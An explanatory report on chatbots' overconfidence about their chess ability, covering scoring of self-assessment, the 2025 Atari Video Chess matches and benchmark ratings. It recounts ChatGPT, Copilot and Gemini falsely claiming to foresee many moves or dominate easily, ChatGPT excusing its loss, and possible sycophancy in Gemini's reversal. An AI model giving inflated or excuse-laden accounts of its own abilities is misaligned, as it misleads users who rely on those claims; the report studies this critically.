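# Chatbots' overconfidence about their game-playing ability, and how they respond to their own results

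## Background: how a chatbot plays a game and how its self-assessment is scored

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots can play chess and other board games, though imperfectly. They will also answer when asked how well they play, but their answers often don't match their actual play. The best-known cases are from 2025, when chatbots that had boasted about their chess played an Atari program from the 1970s.

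A chatbot's response to a loss is harder to interpret. If it says that it is a poor player, its estimate of its own ability may have improved, or only its wording may have changed. Telling these apart requires some understanding of how the model produces a move and a way to score its self-assessment numerically. Self-assessment here means what the chatbot says about its own ability or its chance of success.

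### Writing a move

A language model writes all its output, including chess moves, one token at a time. Tokens are short chunks of text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained small models on nothing but move lists, which makes the process easy to see. They used a notation called UCI (Universal Chess Interface), which gives the square a piece leaves and then the square where it lands, so a bishop going from f1 to b5 is "f1b5". Each square was one token. Suppose the model has the first six half-moves of a game and then the token "f1". The bishop on f1 has five legal destinations in that position. If the model continues with "g1", it has probably not registered that the piece is a bishop, because bishops don't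 move sideways. If it continues with "g2", it has probably missed the pawn standing there. To write a legal move at all, the model has to work out whose turn it is, where every piece stands and which pieces can move. Chess strategy comes on top of that. (A commercial chatbot's tokens need not line up so neatly with the squares, but the principle is the same.)

A plain chat window has no board, so the model has to reconstruct the position from the moves listed in the conversation. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) describe a full position with 75 labels, which cover the contents of the 64 squares, the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any pawn capture available only on that turn, and two move counters. They count a reconstruction as correct only if all 75 labels are right. Earlier research, they note, found that Transformers (the network design behind most chatbots)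 struggle with this kind of tracking. In their own tests, the smallest Transformers did much worse than recurrent networks, which update a running internal state after each move. As the networks grew, most of the difference disappeared on real human games, but a gap remained on games of random legal moves. The networks were tiny and trained only for this task, so the result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. It does suggest that a model can do well on familiar-looking positions even if it tracks the board poorly.

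Although a chatbot has no separately stored board, a language model can learn to track one internally. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter model on 16 million game transcripts without giving it the rules, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. He then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe got 99.6% of squares right, against about 75% for a network with random weights. He also deleted a piece from this internal board while leaving the move list unchanged. The model's moves were then legal on the altered board 92% of the time, compared with about 41% without the edit. So the network had built something like a board and was using it to choose moves. These results don't show whether a general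 chatbot, for which chess is a small part of the training text, has an equally accurate one.

Karvonen's model also estimated how strong the players in a transcript were, since that helps to predict their next move. When he raised this internal estimate, the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. A model that continues a badly played game may be imitating bad players, which makes its strength hard to determine even before anyone asks it to assess itself.

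A chess engine such as Stockfish works very differently from a chatbot. It is built only to play chess, keeps the exact position in memory, and generates the legal moves by rule. It then looks ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best prospects. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero, an engine that uses a neural network to search more selectively, searched 80 thousand.

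A chatbot normally has no such search program. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and can compare a few candidate moves in those steps, but the comparison is still text, and nothing checks the positions they describe against the game's rules.

Researchers can add the missing parts. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to do this. In one, a separate controller runs the search and calls the language model. In the other, the model learns to write out a whole search tree as text within a single answer. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) connects a language model to the engine lc0 and uses software to keep track of the board and the move history. If a chatbot connected this way claims to play well, it is mostly describing lc0's ability.

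Most tests put some software, called a harness, around the model, even when they don't give it an engine. The harness determines how the model sees the board, whether it gets a list of legal moves, how many retries it has and which tools it can use, so a claim about playing strength is incomplete without a description of it. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the software holds the board, and the model can ask to see the position, ask for the legal moves, or submit a move as a line of text. It loses the game if it makes three invalid attempts in a row. It gets no history, so it has to work out each move afresh. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a different harness, used in the text-only chess competition in Kaggle's Game Arena. There, the prompt contained both the position and the moves so far, but the models had no list of legal moves and no engine.

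A chatbot generates claims about its playing ability token by token, just as it generates its moves. Nothing in that process ties a claim such as "I play at about 1800" to a record of its game results.

### What a rating claim implies

The 1800 in that sentence is an Elo rating, a number for playing strength from which one can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

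E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5. An advantage of 200 points gives about 0.76.

Suppose a model claims a rating of 1800 but actually plays at 758, the peak that Kolasani and colleagues estimated for OpenAI's o3 model at its low reasoning setting. Its opponent is rated 1200. With the claimed rating, the exponent is (1200 − 1800)/400 = −1.5, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.032), or about 0.97. With the true rating, the exponent is (1200 − 758)/400 = 1.105, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 12.7), or about 0.07. Over ten games, the expected total is nearly ten points at the claimed rating and less than one at the true rating.

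The choice of opponent matters a lot here. Against a beginner rated 250, the same false claim implies a score of almost exactly 1, and the true figure is about 0.95, so a few easy wins would make the claim look accurate.

Ratings also measure strength only relative to the pool of players that produced them. An 1800 on one website and an 1800 from the World Chess Federation are not the same strength, so a chatbot's claimed rating is ambiguous if it doesn't name the pool. Differences between pools might explain a gap of a hundred points between the claimed and measured ratings, but not a gap of a thousand.

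### Boasts, forecasts and estimates after play

A general boast such as "I'm a strong chess player" specifies no opponent or harness, and usually no probability, so no single game can refute it. The claim is easier to check if it includes a rating, because the Elo formula converts a rating into an expected score against any opponent whose rating is known.

Before a match, a model can state its probability of winning, such as "I have a 70% chance of beating this opponent." This is called in-advance confidence. One loss doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since a player with a true 70% chance fails to win about three times in ten. Judging how well the model forecasts therefore requires a set of forecasts.

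The model can also give an estimate after play, before anyone tells it the result. This estimate, called after-the-fact confidence, works well for a chess puzzle or a debate that a judge has yet to decide. It works less well for a finished chess game, because anyone who can read the position can see the checkmate.

A reasoning model asked to predict its success on a short task could first solve the task in its hidden working, so its "prediction" would be an assessment made afterwards. To prevent this, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, set the budget for hidden working to zero when they asked models to predict their success on short programming tasks. This is less of a problem with a full game against an opponent, because the model can't know the opponent's replies in advance.

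Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a number or by reading the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that the second method is consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model may therefore contain more information about its chances than its stated number conveys. In this report, "self-assessment" means the model's stated confidence, since that is what a user sees.

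### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a model states its chance of winning before each of four games. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Game | Stated chance of winning | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | won | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.7 | lost | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.6 | won | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.3 | lost | 0.09 |

Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. Here the model's average predicted success rate is 0.625 and it won half its games, so its overconfidence is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. Barkan and colleagues calculated overconfidence the same way for their programming tasks.

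Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks one will succeed at than to tasks one will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The table has four such pairs, and the success has the higher forecast in three of them (0.9 is higher than both 0.7 and 0.3, while 0.6 is higher only than 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model that gives every game the same number also scores 0.5, however sensible the number. Steyvers and Peters give an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions, although the model was overconfident on those questions.

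The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table adds up to 0.75, so the score is 0.75/4, or about 0.19. Saying 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Because the Brier score combines the other measures, it is less useful for finding out what is wrong with a forecaster than for ranking several.

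Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it wins, and four games are too few to judge it. A model that says 70% before each of 100 games is well calibrated at that level if it wins about 70 of them, but not if it wins 40. A model can have zero overconfidence and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it says 90% before 50 games and 10% before another 50, and wins half of each batch. Its average forecast and its win rate are both 50%, so its overconfidence is zero, but each forecast was 40 percentage points away from the win rate in its batch.

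Suppose the model in the four-game example lowered every forecast by 0.125 after some bad results. Its overconfidence on these games would fall to zero, and its Brier score would improve slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17. Its AUROC would stay at 0.75 because the order of the forecasts would not change. The model would be no better at predicting which games it is likely to win, but an experiment that measured only the average forecast would not detect this lack of improvement.

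A chatbot makes a retraction when it withdraws a claim in words, whether or not its underlying estimate or later decisions change. It makes a calibrated correction when it changes its estimate in a way that fits the amount and relevance of the evidence, and carries that change over to later decisions.

How much a model should change its estimate depends on its track record (the list of actual past results it is shown) and on whether those results are its own or another system's. Consider again the model that claims a rating of 1800. A loss to a 2400-rated player is roughly what the claim predicts (an expected score of 0.03), so the model overreacts if it abandons the claim over that one game. Ten straight losses to a 1200-rated player, however, make the claim untenable under the Elo formula. If the model then apologises for the boast but still predicts a win in game eleven, it has retracted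 the claim without correcting its estimate.

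## The Atari chess matches of 2025: what three chatbots claimed and what followed

In June and July 2025, Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, tried to match three chatbots against Video Chess, a 1979 game for the Atari 2600 console. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot predicted easy wins and lost. Google's Gemini also predicted an easy win, but it withdrew the claim before the match and advised him to cancel it.

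Nearly everything known about these trials comes from Caruso. He described the first two in LinkedIn posts and the third in an interview with The Register, a technology news site, and other outlets repeated his accounts. No complete transcript seems to be available, and Futurism noted that there is no video of the ChatGPT match. Some of the chatbots' statements are quoted directly, but others are known only from Caruso's paraphrase. heise online's *Google's Gemini no longer wants to play chess* points out that this was one developer's experiment, not a study. The trials give examples of a gap between what chatbots claimed and how they played, but they can't show how common that gap is.

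Video Chess is a weak opponent by modern standards. It takes up 4 kilobytes, has no overall strategy and can't calculate more than a move or two ahead, according to PC Gamer's *After conquering ChatGPT, Atari 2600 Video Chess destroys Microsoft Copilot*. But it is a chess engine, like Stockfish, and will usually capture a piece that a player leaves exposed.

### ChatGPT's loss at the beginner level

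The first trial grew out of a conversation between Caruso and ChatGPT about how the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero differ. ChatGPT claimed to be a strong player that would easily beat Video Chess, as Windows Central's *Copilot and ChatGPT went against a 4 KB Atari chess game* recounts. It then asked him to set up a game in Stella, a program that imitates the old console on a modern computer, according to a LinkedIn post quoted in Hong's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, an article for IBM's Think newsletter. Caruso said ChatGPT wanted to find out how quickly it could win.

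Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 'got absolutely wrecked' by Atari 2600 in beginner's chess match* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-4o. Caruso gave it a starting layout to help it identify the pieces, and HotHardware's *Checkmate* reports that he began by feeding it the game's own graphics. ChatGPT mixed up rooks and bishops, missed pawn forks (a pawn attacking two pieces at once) and repeatedly lost track of where the pieces stood. The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine* adds that it forgot which pieces had left the board, even though it gave solid advice and explained tactics. A user who judged its strength by how it talked about chess would have overrated it.

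ChatGPT blamed the Atari's icons, which it called too abstract to recognise. It may have been partly right, since the pieces look crude. The console could draw only a few objects on each line of the screen, so the programmer built the pieces out of horizontal stripes. But ChatGPT did no better after Caruso switched to standard chess notation.

The switch to notation also changed the task, so the result is weaker evidence against the excuse than it seems. With notation, the model no longer has to recognise pictures, but it has to reconstruct the position from the moves. A commenter under Slashdot's *ChatGPT Just Got 'Absolutely Wrecked' at Chess* compared this to playing in your head without a board. ChatGPT may therefore have failed for different reasons with the images and with the notation. Neither reason does much to support its original claim, since strong human players can generally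 follow a game from notation alone.

The match lasted about 90 minutes. Caruso tried to talk ChatGPT out of its worst moves and corrected its picture of the board, according to BGR's *Gemini AI refuses to play chess with Atari after hearing ChatGPT lost* (2025). ChatGPT kept saying it would win if they started over, but eventually conceded. It isn't clear whether they played one long game or several. Most accounts describe a single match, but Tom's Hardware mentions "initial losses" and more than one game session.

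ChatGPT's requests to start over are probably the most informative part of this trial. By then the conversation included its own blunders and Caruso's corrections, yet ChatGPT still predicted a win. A new game would clear away accumulated confusion about the position, which partly justifies the prediction, but ChatGPT had started this match from a clean board too, with a layout supplied for reference, and had still become confused.

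The Decoder reports that some critics objected that Caruso was comparing unlike things, since a chess engine only plays chess. This is a fair objection to using the match as a measure of general intelligence, but a weaker one to using it as a check on ChatGPT's self-assessment, because ChatGPT had predicted an easy win over that engine.

### Copilot's promise to keep track of the board

Caruso repeated the experiment with Copilot a few weeks later. BGR describes Copilot as essentially a version of ChatGPT, so the two trials are not fully independent.

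Before the game, Copilot claimed that it could think 10 to 15 moves ahead. It said it would look only 3 to 5 moves ahead against the Atari, because the console played "suboptimal moves" that Copilot could exploit without deep calculation. An ordinary chatbot doesn't run this kind of search. Ten moves ahead means twenty half-moves. If each position offers about 30 legal moves, the round figure that Hong uses, there are 30^20 possible continuations, which is more than 10^29. Engines can look that far ahead only because they discard almost all of them. Nothing in Caruso's account suggests that Copilot had an engine.

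Caruso then told Copilot that ChatGPT had lost largely because it couldn't keep track of the board. Copilot answered that it would remember previous moves, so their match should go much more smoothly. It promised a "strong fight" and asked for a screenshot after every Atari move, which Caruso supplied.

By the seventh turn, Copilot had lost two pawns, a knight and a bishop in exchange for one pawn. On the usual scale, where a pawn counts 1 and a knight or bishop 3, it was seven points behind. It was also telling Caruso to put its queen directly in front of the Atari's queen, which could capture it on the next turn. A player who looks even one move ahead would normally avoid this.

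Caruso asked Copilot to draw the board as it understood it, and the drawing didn't match the last screenshot he had sent, Windows Central reports. Copilot had said it would remember the moves, but it hardly needed to, because each screenshot showed where every piece stood. So poor memory can't fully explain the failure. Copilot also seems to have been unable to read the screenshot reliably, or not to have used what it read. Either way, its stated remedy didn't solve the problem Caruso had warned it about.

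Copilot offered to reset the board or carry on. Caruso replied that Copilot wouldn't win with such a handicap and that it was time to concede. Copilot wrote, "You're absolutely right, Bob," and "Atari's earned the win this round." It added that it would tip its "digital king" to the machine that had beaten it.

Hong attributes the speech to Gemini, which is almost certainly a mistake. The words describe a finished game, and Gemini's match never took place. PC Gamer reports them as Copilot's reply when Caruso suggested it concede, in an article that covers only the first two matches.

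The speech is a limited response to failure. Copilot conceded only after Caruso told it to, when the game was plainly lost. In the passages that reached the press, it didn't retract its claim about 10 to 15 moves, and the phrase "this round" left room for a better result in the next one.

### Gemini's retraction

By mid-July people were asking Caruso how Gemini would do, and he began with a similar pregame conversation. Gemini said it would dominate the Atari. It described itself as more than a large language model and closer to a modern chess engine that could "think millions of moves ahead and evaluate endless positions", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI backed out of a chess match*.

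This is wrong about chess engines as well as about Gemini. Engines examine millions of positions, but no player or engine can look millions of moves ahead, because games end long before that. The 1956 game between Donald Byrne and Bobby Fischer that Hong uses as an illustration took 41 moves. Gemini's description resembles an account of Stockfish that gives the number of positions examined as the number of moves looked ahead.

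Gemini then cited articles about Caruso's earlier matches as evidence that ordinary language models are poor at chess compared with itself. Caruso told it that he had run those matches, and Gemini asked whether any surprising or amusing moments had stood out. He answered that the "misplaced confidence" of both chatbots had stood out. Both had predicted easy victories, and now Gemini had said that it would dominate the Atari.

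Gemini then reversed its position. It wrote that it had hallucinated its chess ability, meaning that it had made fluent but false claims about it. It now expected to "struggle immensely" against Video Chess. It called cancelling the match the most "time-efficient and sensible decision", and the game never took place.

Accounts differ on how the earlier losses came up. heise online writes that Caruso told Gemini about them. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini crumbles in the face of Atari Chess challenge* says he reminded Gemini that he had organised the matches, which fits either version. PC Gamer, BGR and Landymore, in *Google’s AI Refuses to Even Play Chess Against 1977 Atari*, say that Gemini produced the articles itself. These three accounts describe the exchange in more detail and agree with one another, so their version is probably better, although all of them depend on the same interview.

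If they are right, Gemini already had the news of both losses while it was still boasting, and it used that news to support the boast. Its mistake was the premise that it was a chess engine. If that had been true, two defeats of language models would have had no bearing on its chances. If Gemini already had the news, Caruso's remark about confidence added very little information beyond the fact that the losers had made the same prediction. The remark mainly connected the losses to Gemini's own chances. Landymore suspects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right.

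Caruso took a kinder view, telling The Register that such "reality checks" make AI more reliable and trustworthy. The new estimate was more plausible than the old one because two similar systems had lost to the same weak opponent, which is decent evidence for a chatbot with no better information about its own strength.

But those were other systems' failures, and Gemini had no results of its own to learn from. BGR points out that because Gemini never played, nobody knows how it would have done. Heise online suggests that reasoning models might play considerably better than the standard version of ChatGPT that Caruso used, so "struggle immensely" could have been too pessimistic. Gemini gave no probability before or after the remark, and there was no result to compare one with, so neither its earlier overconfidence nor its later accuracy can be measured.

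Gemini's refusal to play is at least consistent with its retraction. But it isn't strong evidence that Gemini had come to judge its ability accurately, because it came in the same conversation and Gemini lost nothing by refusing. A better test would have been to ask about a different weak opponent in a new chat and see whether Gemini boasted again.

### Why Copilot and Gemini reacted differently

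Before any play, both Copilot and Gemini had information about another chatbot's defeat by the Atari. Copilot remained confident, while Gemini gave up its claim. The conversations differed in other ways that could explain this, so it may not mean that Gemini is more likely than Copilot to adjust to bad news.

Caruso told Copilot that ChatGPT had lost because it couldn't keep track of the board. This gave Copilot a specific problem to address, and it offered a remedy. With Gemini, he criticised the confidence itself and pointed to the sentence in which Gemini had just displayed it. A promise about screenshots or memory would not have answered that criticism. Copilot also had information about only one loss, whereas Gemini had articles about two.

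The difference may also be due to chance, since the same chatbot can give different answers to the same message. With only one conversation per chatbot, we can't tell whether Copilot would usually have stayed confident or Gemini would usually have backed down. Telling the explanations apart would require many conversations in which both chatbots received the same news in the same words.

Copilot eventually conceded when Caruso told it during the game that it should. In both trials, the chatbot changed its stance right after he told it, more or less openly, that the stance was untenable. Copilot was also in a lost position by then, so it is hard to say how much it conceded because of the result rather than the instruction.

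### ChatGPT hears about its own defeat

For her IBM article, Hong asked ChatGPT how it felt about losing a chess game to a 1979 Atari console game. ChatGPT treated the defeat as hypothetical, replying that it would "probably say" something like "Touché, silicon ancestor". Hong told it that the match had really happened and gave it a link to a news report.

ChatGPT first repeated her correction almost word for word. It then summarised the match, mentioning Caruso, the June 2025 date, the beginner mode, about 90 minutes of play, the confusion of rooks and bishops, the missed pawn forks and the concession. The summary agrees with the press coverage. But ChatGPT had no memory of the game, since Caruso's conversation with it was not part of Hong's. Its information about the defeat came from text about the match, just as Gemini's information about the defeats of ChatGPT and Copilot had come from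 text about those matches.

A chatbot can therefore recount its own failure correctly once someone tells it what happened. Hong's exchange doesn't show whether this lowers the chatbot's estimate of its own play, because she didn't ask ChatGPT how it would do in a rematch.

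## How well chatbots play chess, and why the answer depends on the test

GPT-4o, apparently the model that lost to the Atari, can't reliably beat an opponent that moves at random. On one unofficial leaderboard, the best chatbots had ratings typical of good club players by late 2026. Whether a chatbot's boast is false therefore depends a lot on the model. It also depends on the test, because the same model can look far stronger or weaker under a different test harness. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, call the existing chess tests of language models ad hoc and narrow, which makes the models' ability hard to measure.

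### Games against a random player

Kolasani and colleagues started with about the weakest opponent possible, a program that picks at random from the legal moves. Each model played 30 games as Black, and games with no winner after 100 moves counted as draws. The harness listed the legal moves on request, so the model didn't have to work them out.

Most models still couldn't win consistently. On average, reasoning models checkmated the random player in 45% of games and non-reasoning models in less than 1%. The random player checkmated non-reasoning models in only about 3% of games. Those models lost 72% of their games by breaking the harness's rules, either by sending invalid replies or by using up their ten turns of conversation without making a move. The averages leave out another 35 models that lost every game this way.

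GPT-4o had a different problem, which was that it could follow the format and pick legal moves but hardly ever turned them into a checkmate. In a larger set of 71 games, its November 2024 version won 3, lost 6 and drew 62, with every draw coming at the move limit. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won all 48 of its games. It came out in April 2025, so OpenAI already had a much better player than GPT-4o when Caruso ran the Atari match.

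The models also differed in how often they blundered. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, blundered on 31% of its moves, while the reasoning model o4-mini (medium) blundered on 4%.

### A rating from games against an engine

A random player is too weak to separate the best models, so Kolasani and colleagues had several reasoning models play Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its settings correspond roughly to ratings on the website chess.com, where the average player is rated 611 and the top player 2839. o3 at its low reasoning setting had the highest rating of the models, 758, which is slightly above average. The other models tested against Dragon were below average.

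The figure of 758 is only a rough measure of o3's strength. o3 scored 82% against the setting rated 250, 72% against the one rated 750 and 3% against the one rated 1375. With the paper's 35-point allowance for always playing Black, the Elo formula converts these scores to ratings of about 550, 950 and 800. These ratings should be closer together if a single number describes o3's strength well.

Chance explains some of the spread, since each result comes from only about 33 games. Timeouts may explain some of it too. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes took more than ten minutes to reply, which the harness counted as a loss in games against Dragon. Such a rule lowers a model's score most against weak opponents, because the model would otherwise have won most of those games. Still, a score of 3% against a 1375-rated opponent makes it very unlikely that o3 played at 1800 under these conditions.

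### Games between chatbots

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, had 13 language models play more than 800 games, mostly against each other. They computed ratings with the Glicko system, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. There were four modes of play:

- In Bullet, the model had to give its move without writing out any reasoning.
- In Blitz, meant for non-reasoning models, it could reason first if it chose to.
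- In Standard, meant for reasoning models, it had to reason first.
- In Blindfold, it saw only the moves so far, as a conversation, and had to reconstruct the board.

None of the 13 models beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur human players. o3 came closest. A few models had lower ratings than a player that picks moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games through illegal moves or replies in the wrong format.

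Liu and colleagues also gave the models 1,008 chess puzzles, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution. o3 solved 56% of them, and no other chatbot reached 15%. Maia-1100 solved 75%. In mid-2025, then, most chatbots were bad at chess, but o3 was much better than the rest.

### How games go wrong

In another test, Liu and colleagues gave the models 1,000 positions from real games and asked for one move in each. With a list of legal moves in the prompt, most models chose a legal move more than 90% of the time. Without the list, o3 still did so 98% of the time, but the rate fell to 83% for DeepSeek-R1, 72% for GPT-4.1 and 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, it was 10%.

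Even rare errors add up over a game. If a model has a 99.5% chance of choosing a legal move each time, and its errors are independent, it will try at least one illegal move in about 18% of 40-move games. At 98%, it will do so in more than half of them. A test that ends the game at the first illegal move would therefore give a much lower rating than one that allows retries.

An illegal move often means that the model has lost track of the position, but not always. Kolasani and colleagues saw models request the list of legal moves and then play a move that wasn't on it. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which piece was on a given square, it answered correctly 98% of the time, yet more than a quarter of its moves were illegal when it wasn't given a list of legal ones.

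Blindfold play is closer to an ordinary chat. The test conversations averaged 47 turns. When the models had no list of legal moves, the share of legal moves from Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking, a ByteDance reasoning model, fell from 91% in Standard mode to 44% in Blindfold. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 83% to 45%, and o3 from 98% to 87%. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that Doubao and DeepSeek-R1 tried to rebuild the board from the move history, and had particular trouble in conversations of more than 90 turns.

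The length of the conversation, by contrast, made little difference to non-reasoning models in general, and GPT-4.1 was about as likely to choose a legal move in Blindfold as in Blitz. Liu and colleagues found that several non-reasoning models mostly continued from the last move without reconstructing the position. This resembles imitating the look of a chess game, which can produce legal moves fairly often but is a poor way to find good ones.

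Chatbots are often seen to start a game well and then play badly, and this pattern has more than one possible cause. A reasoning model may fail to reconstruct the position once the game gets long. Another model may never have tracked the board properly, and may get through the opening because opening moves are so common in the training text.

### What the harness supplies

The same model can get very different results against the same kind of opponent when the harness changes. In games that Kolasani and colleagues ran, GPT-4o scored 48% against a random player. An unofficial leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, rates the same November 2024 version at −53 after 211 games and fixes a random player's rating at 400. (Ratings can be negative because only the differences between them matter.) By the Elo formula, GPT-4o should score only about 7% against the random player in the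 leaderboard's test.

The rules about illegal moves probably explain most of this. The leaderboard's harness gives the model the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If the model tries an illegal move, it gets one retry, and it forfeits the game if that is illegal too. GPT-4o's first attempts were legal 83.5% of the time. If its retries were no more likely to be legal, it would forfeit about two-thirds of its games within 40 moves, while a random player never makes an illegal move.

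Kolasani and colleagues varied their harness while keeping the random opponent. In the standard version, o4-mini at its low setting scored 73%. It scored 97% when the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move. Replacing the standard version's picture-like board with FEN, a one-line text code for a position, raised the score to 95%. Also removing the list of legal moves brought it down to 87%. Grok 3 Mini depended much more on the list, and fell from 63% to 37% without it. With 30 games per version, the smaller differences could be chance, but Grok 3 Mini's drop probably isn't.

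Some models are better at chess than at following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% against the random player and forfeited many games because its replies were in the wrong format. Kolasani and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write the final reply after reading suggestions from Gemini and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini. The score rose to 79%, and every game finished properly. GPT-4.1 alone had scored 44%, so Gemini is a fair amount better at chess than its low score suggested.

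The reasoning effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. Against Dragon's weakest setting, o3-mini scored 11% with low effort, 40% with medium and 68% with high. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 1963 with high effort and 623 with medium, based on at least 34 games for each. More effort doesn't always help, as GPT-5.5 is rated 523 with low effort and 378 with high on the same leaderboard. Someone who asks "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" how well it plays usually doesn't specify a setting, and the answer may not mention one.

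Tools could make a larger difference than any of this. A chatbot that can run code might write a small search program. If it can also install software, it might download Stockfish, and a boast that is false of the model alone could then be true of the model with Stockfish. But there seems to be no published rating for a current general chatbot allowed to do either, so the size of the effect is unknown for these products. Chess Arena, a hobby server with nearly the same name as the test by Liu and colleagues, accounts for such differences by attaching each rating to a configuration, which must include the model, provider and harness, and can include the reasoning effort and the tools allowed.

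### Why o3 has four different ratings

Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, opened its Game Arena for contests between AI models in August 2025. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that o3 came first in chess, with an estimated human rating of 1686, ahead of xAI's Grok 4 at 1395. Each pair of models played at least 40 games, without tools. (The original plan, in Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, was for more than a hundred.)

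That gives o3 ratings in four tests:

| Test | o3 | Random player | Basis of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | 758 | −122 | chess.com ratings, through the engine Dragon |
| Liu and colleagues | 1948 | 1524 | games within the test, starting from 1500 |
| Kaggle, from Chessdom | 1686 | not reported | estimated human rating |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | 1334 | 400 (fixed) | Lichess ratings, through several engines |

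A chatbot that claimed a rating of 1700 for o3 could accurately cite the Kaggle figure, and a sceptic could just as accurately cite 758. The two ratings come from different pools and harnesses, so the difference between them doesn't measure anything about the model.

The two tests can be roughly compared through a shared opponent, Maia-1100. o3 was 272 points below it in the games that Liu and colleagues ran and 294 points below it on the Lichess-based leaderboard, so the two gaps are surprisingly similar. The gap between o3 and the random player differs much more, at 424 points in the first test and 934 in the second. A random player may do better in a pool where many opponents forfeit, which would narrow the gap.

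### Ratings for the newest models

In February, Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess leaderboard and had improved significantly on Gemini 2.5. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and launched the Game Arena with Kaggle, but the Lichess-based leaderboard also shows large gains for these models. Kelly's update and the paper by Kolasani and colleagues both came out before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

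*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* covers GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. In November 2026, it listed GPT-6 Astra on high effort at 1996 after 61 games, with a 95% interval from 1895 to 2096. Gemini 4 Argon was rated 2025 on medium effort after 36 games, and 2124 on high effort after only six. Claude Opus 5.5 on high effort had played only four games and lost three of them. Its rating was 1783, with an interval from 1410 to 2156, which is too wide to tell an ordinary player from a strong one. The highest-rated chatbot was Gemini 4 Carbon on medium effort, at 2243 after 13 games.

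Maia-1100, which no chatbot could beat in the 2025 test, is rated 1628 on this scale, and the stronger Maia-1900 is rated 1816. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are rated above both, and more than 99% of their first attempts at a move are legal. The general claim that chatbots can't play a legal game of chess, or can't match an amateur, is therefore out of date. However, the leaderboard's author expects the chatbots to do worse against people than their ratings imply, because people are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

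Not every new chatbot plays well. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023 that doesn't use extended reasoning, is rated 1643 on the same leaderboard, more than 1,000 points above any version of GPT-5.5. The ordinary chat version of GPT-3.5 is at the bottom, with −500. General ability is evidently a poor guide to chess ability, for a user and probably also for a model estimating its own strength.

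ChessBench, a separate site, lists much lower ratings. According to a secondhand copy of its table from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 1149 and GPT-5.5 was second with 1119. The top five included none of the three newer models. The ratings may be lower only because the scale is different, but that can't explain why the two leaders are 30 points apart there and more than 1,500 apart on the Lichess-based leaderboard. Presumably the harness or the reasoning settings differ. Until someone runs the same models through both, the ratings near 2000 are best treated as results for one set-up.

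### The 2025 claims, applied to current models

Gemini's claim that it could think millions of moves ahead is still false. Its claim to be close to a modern chess engine is also false for a model without tools.

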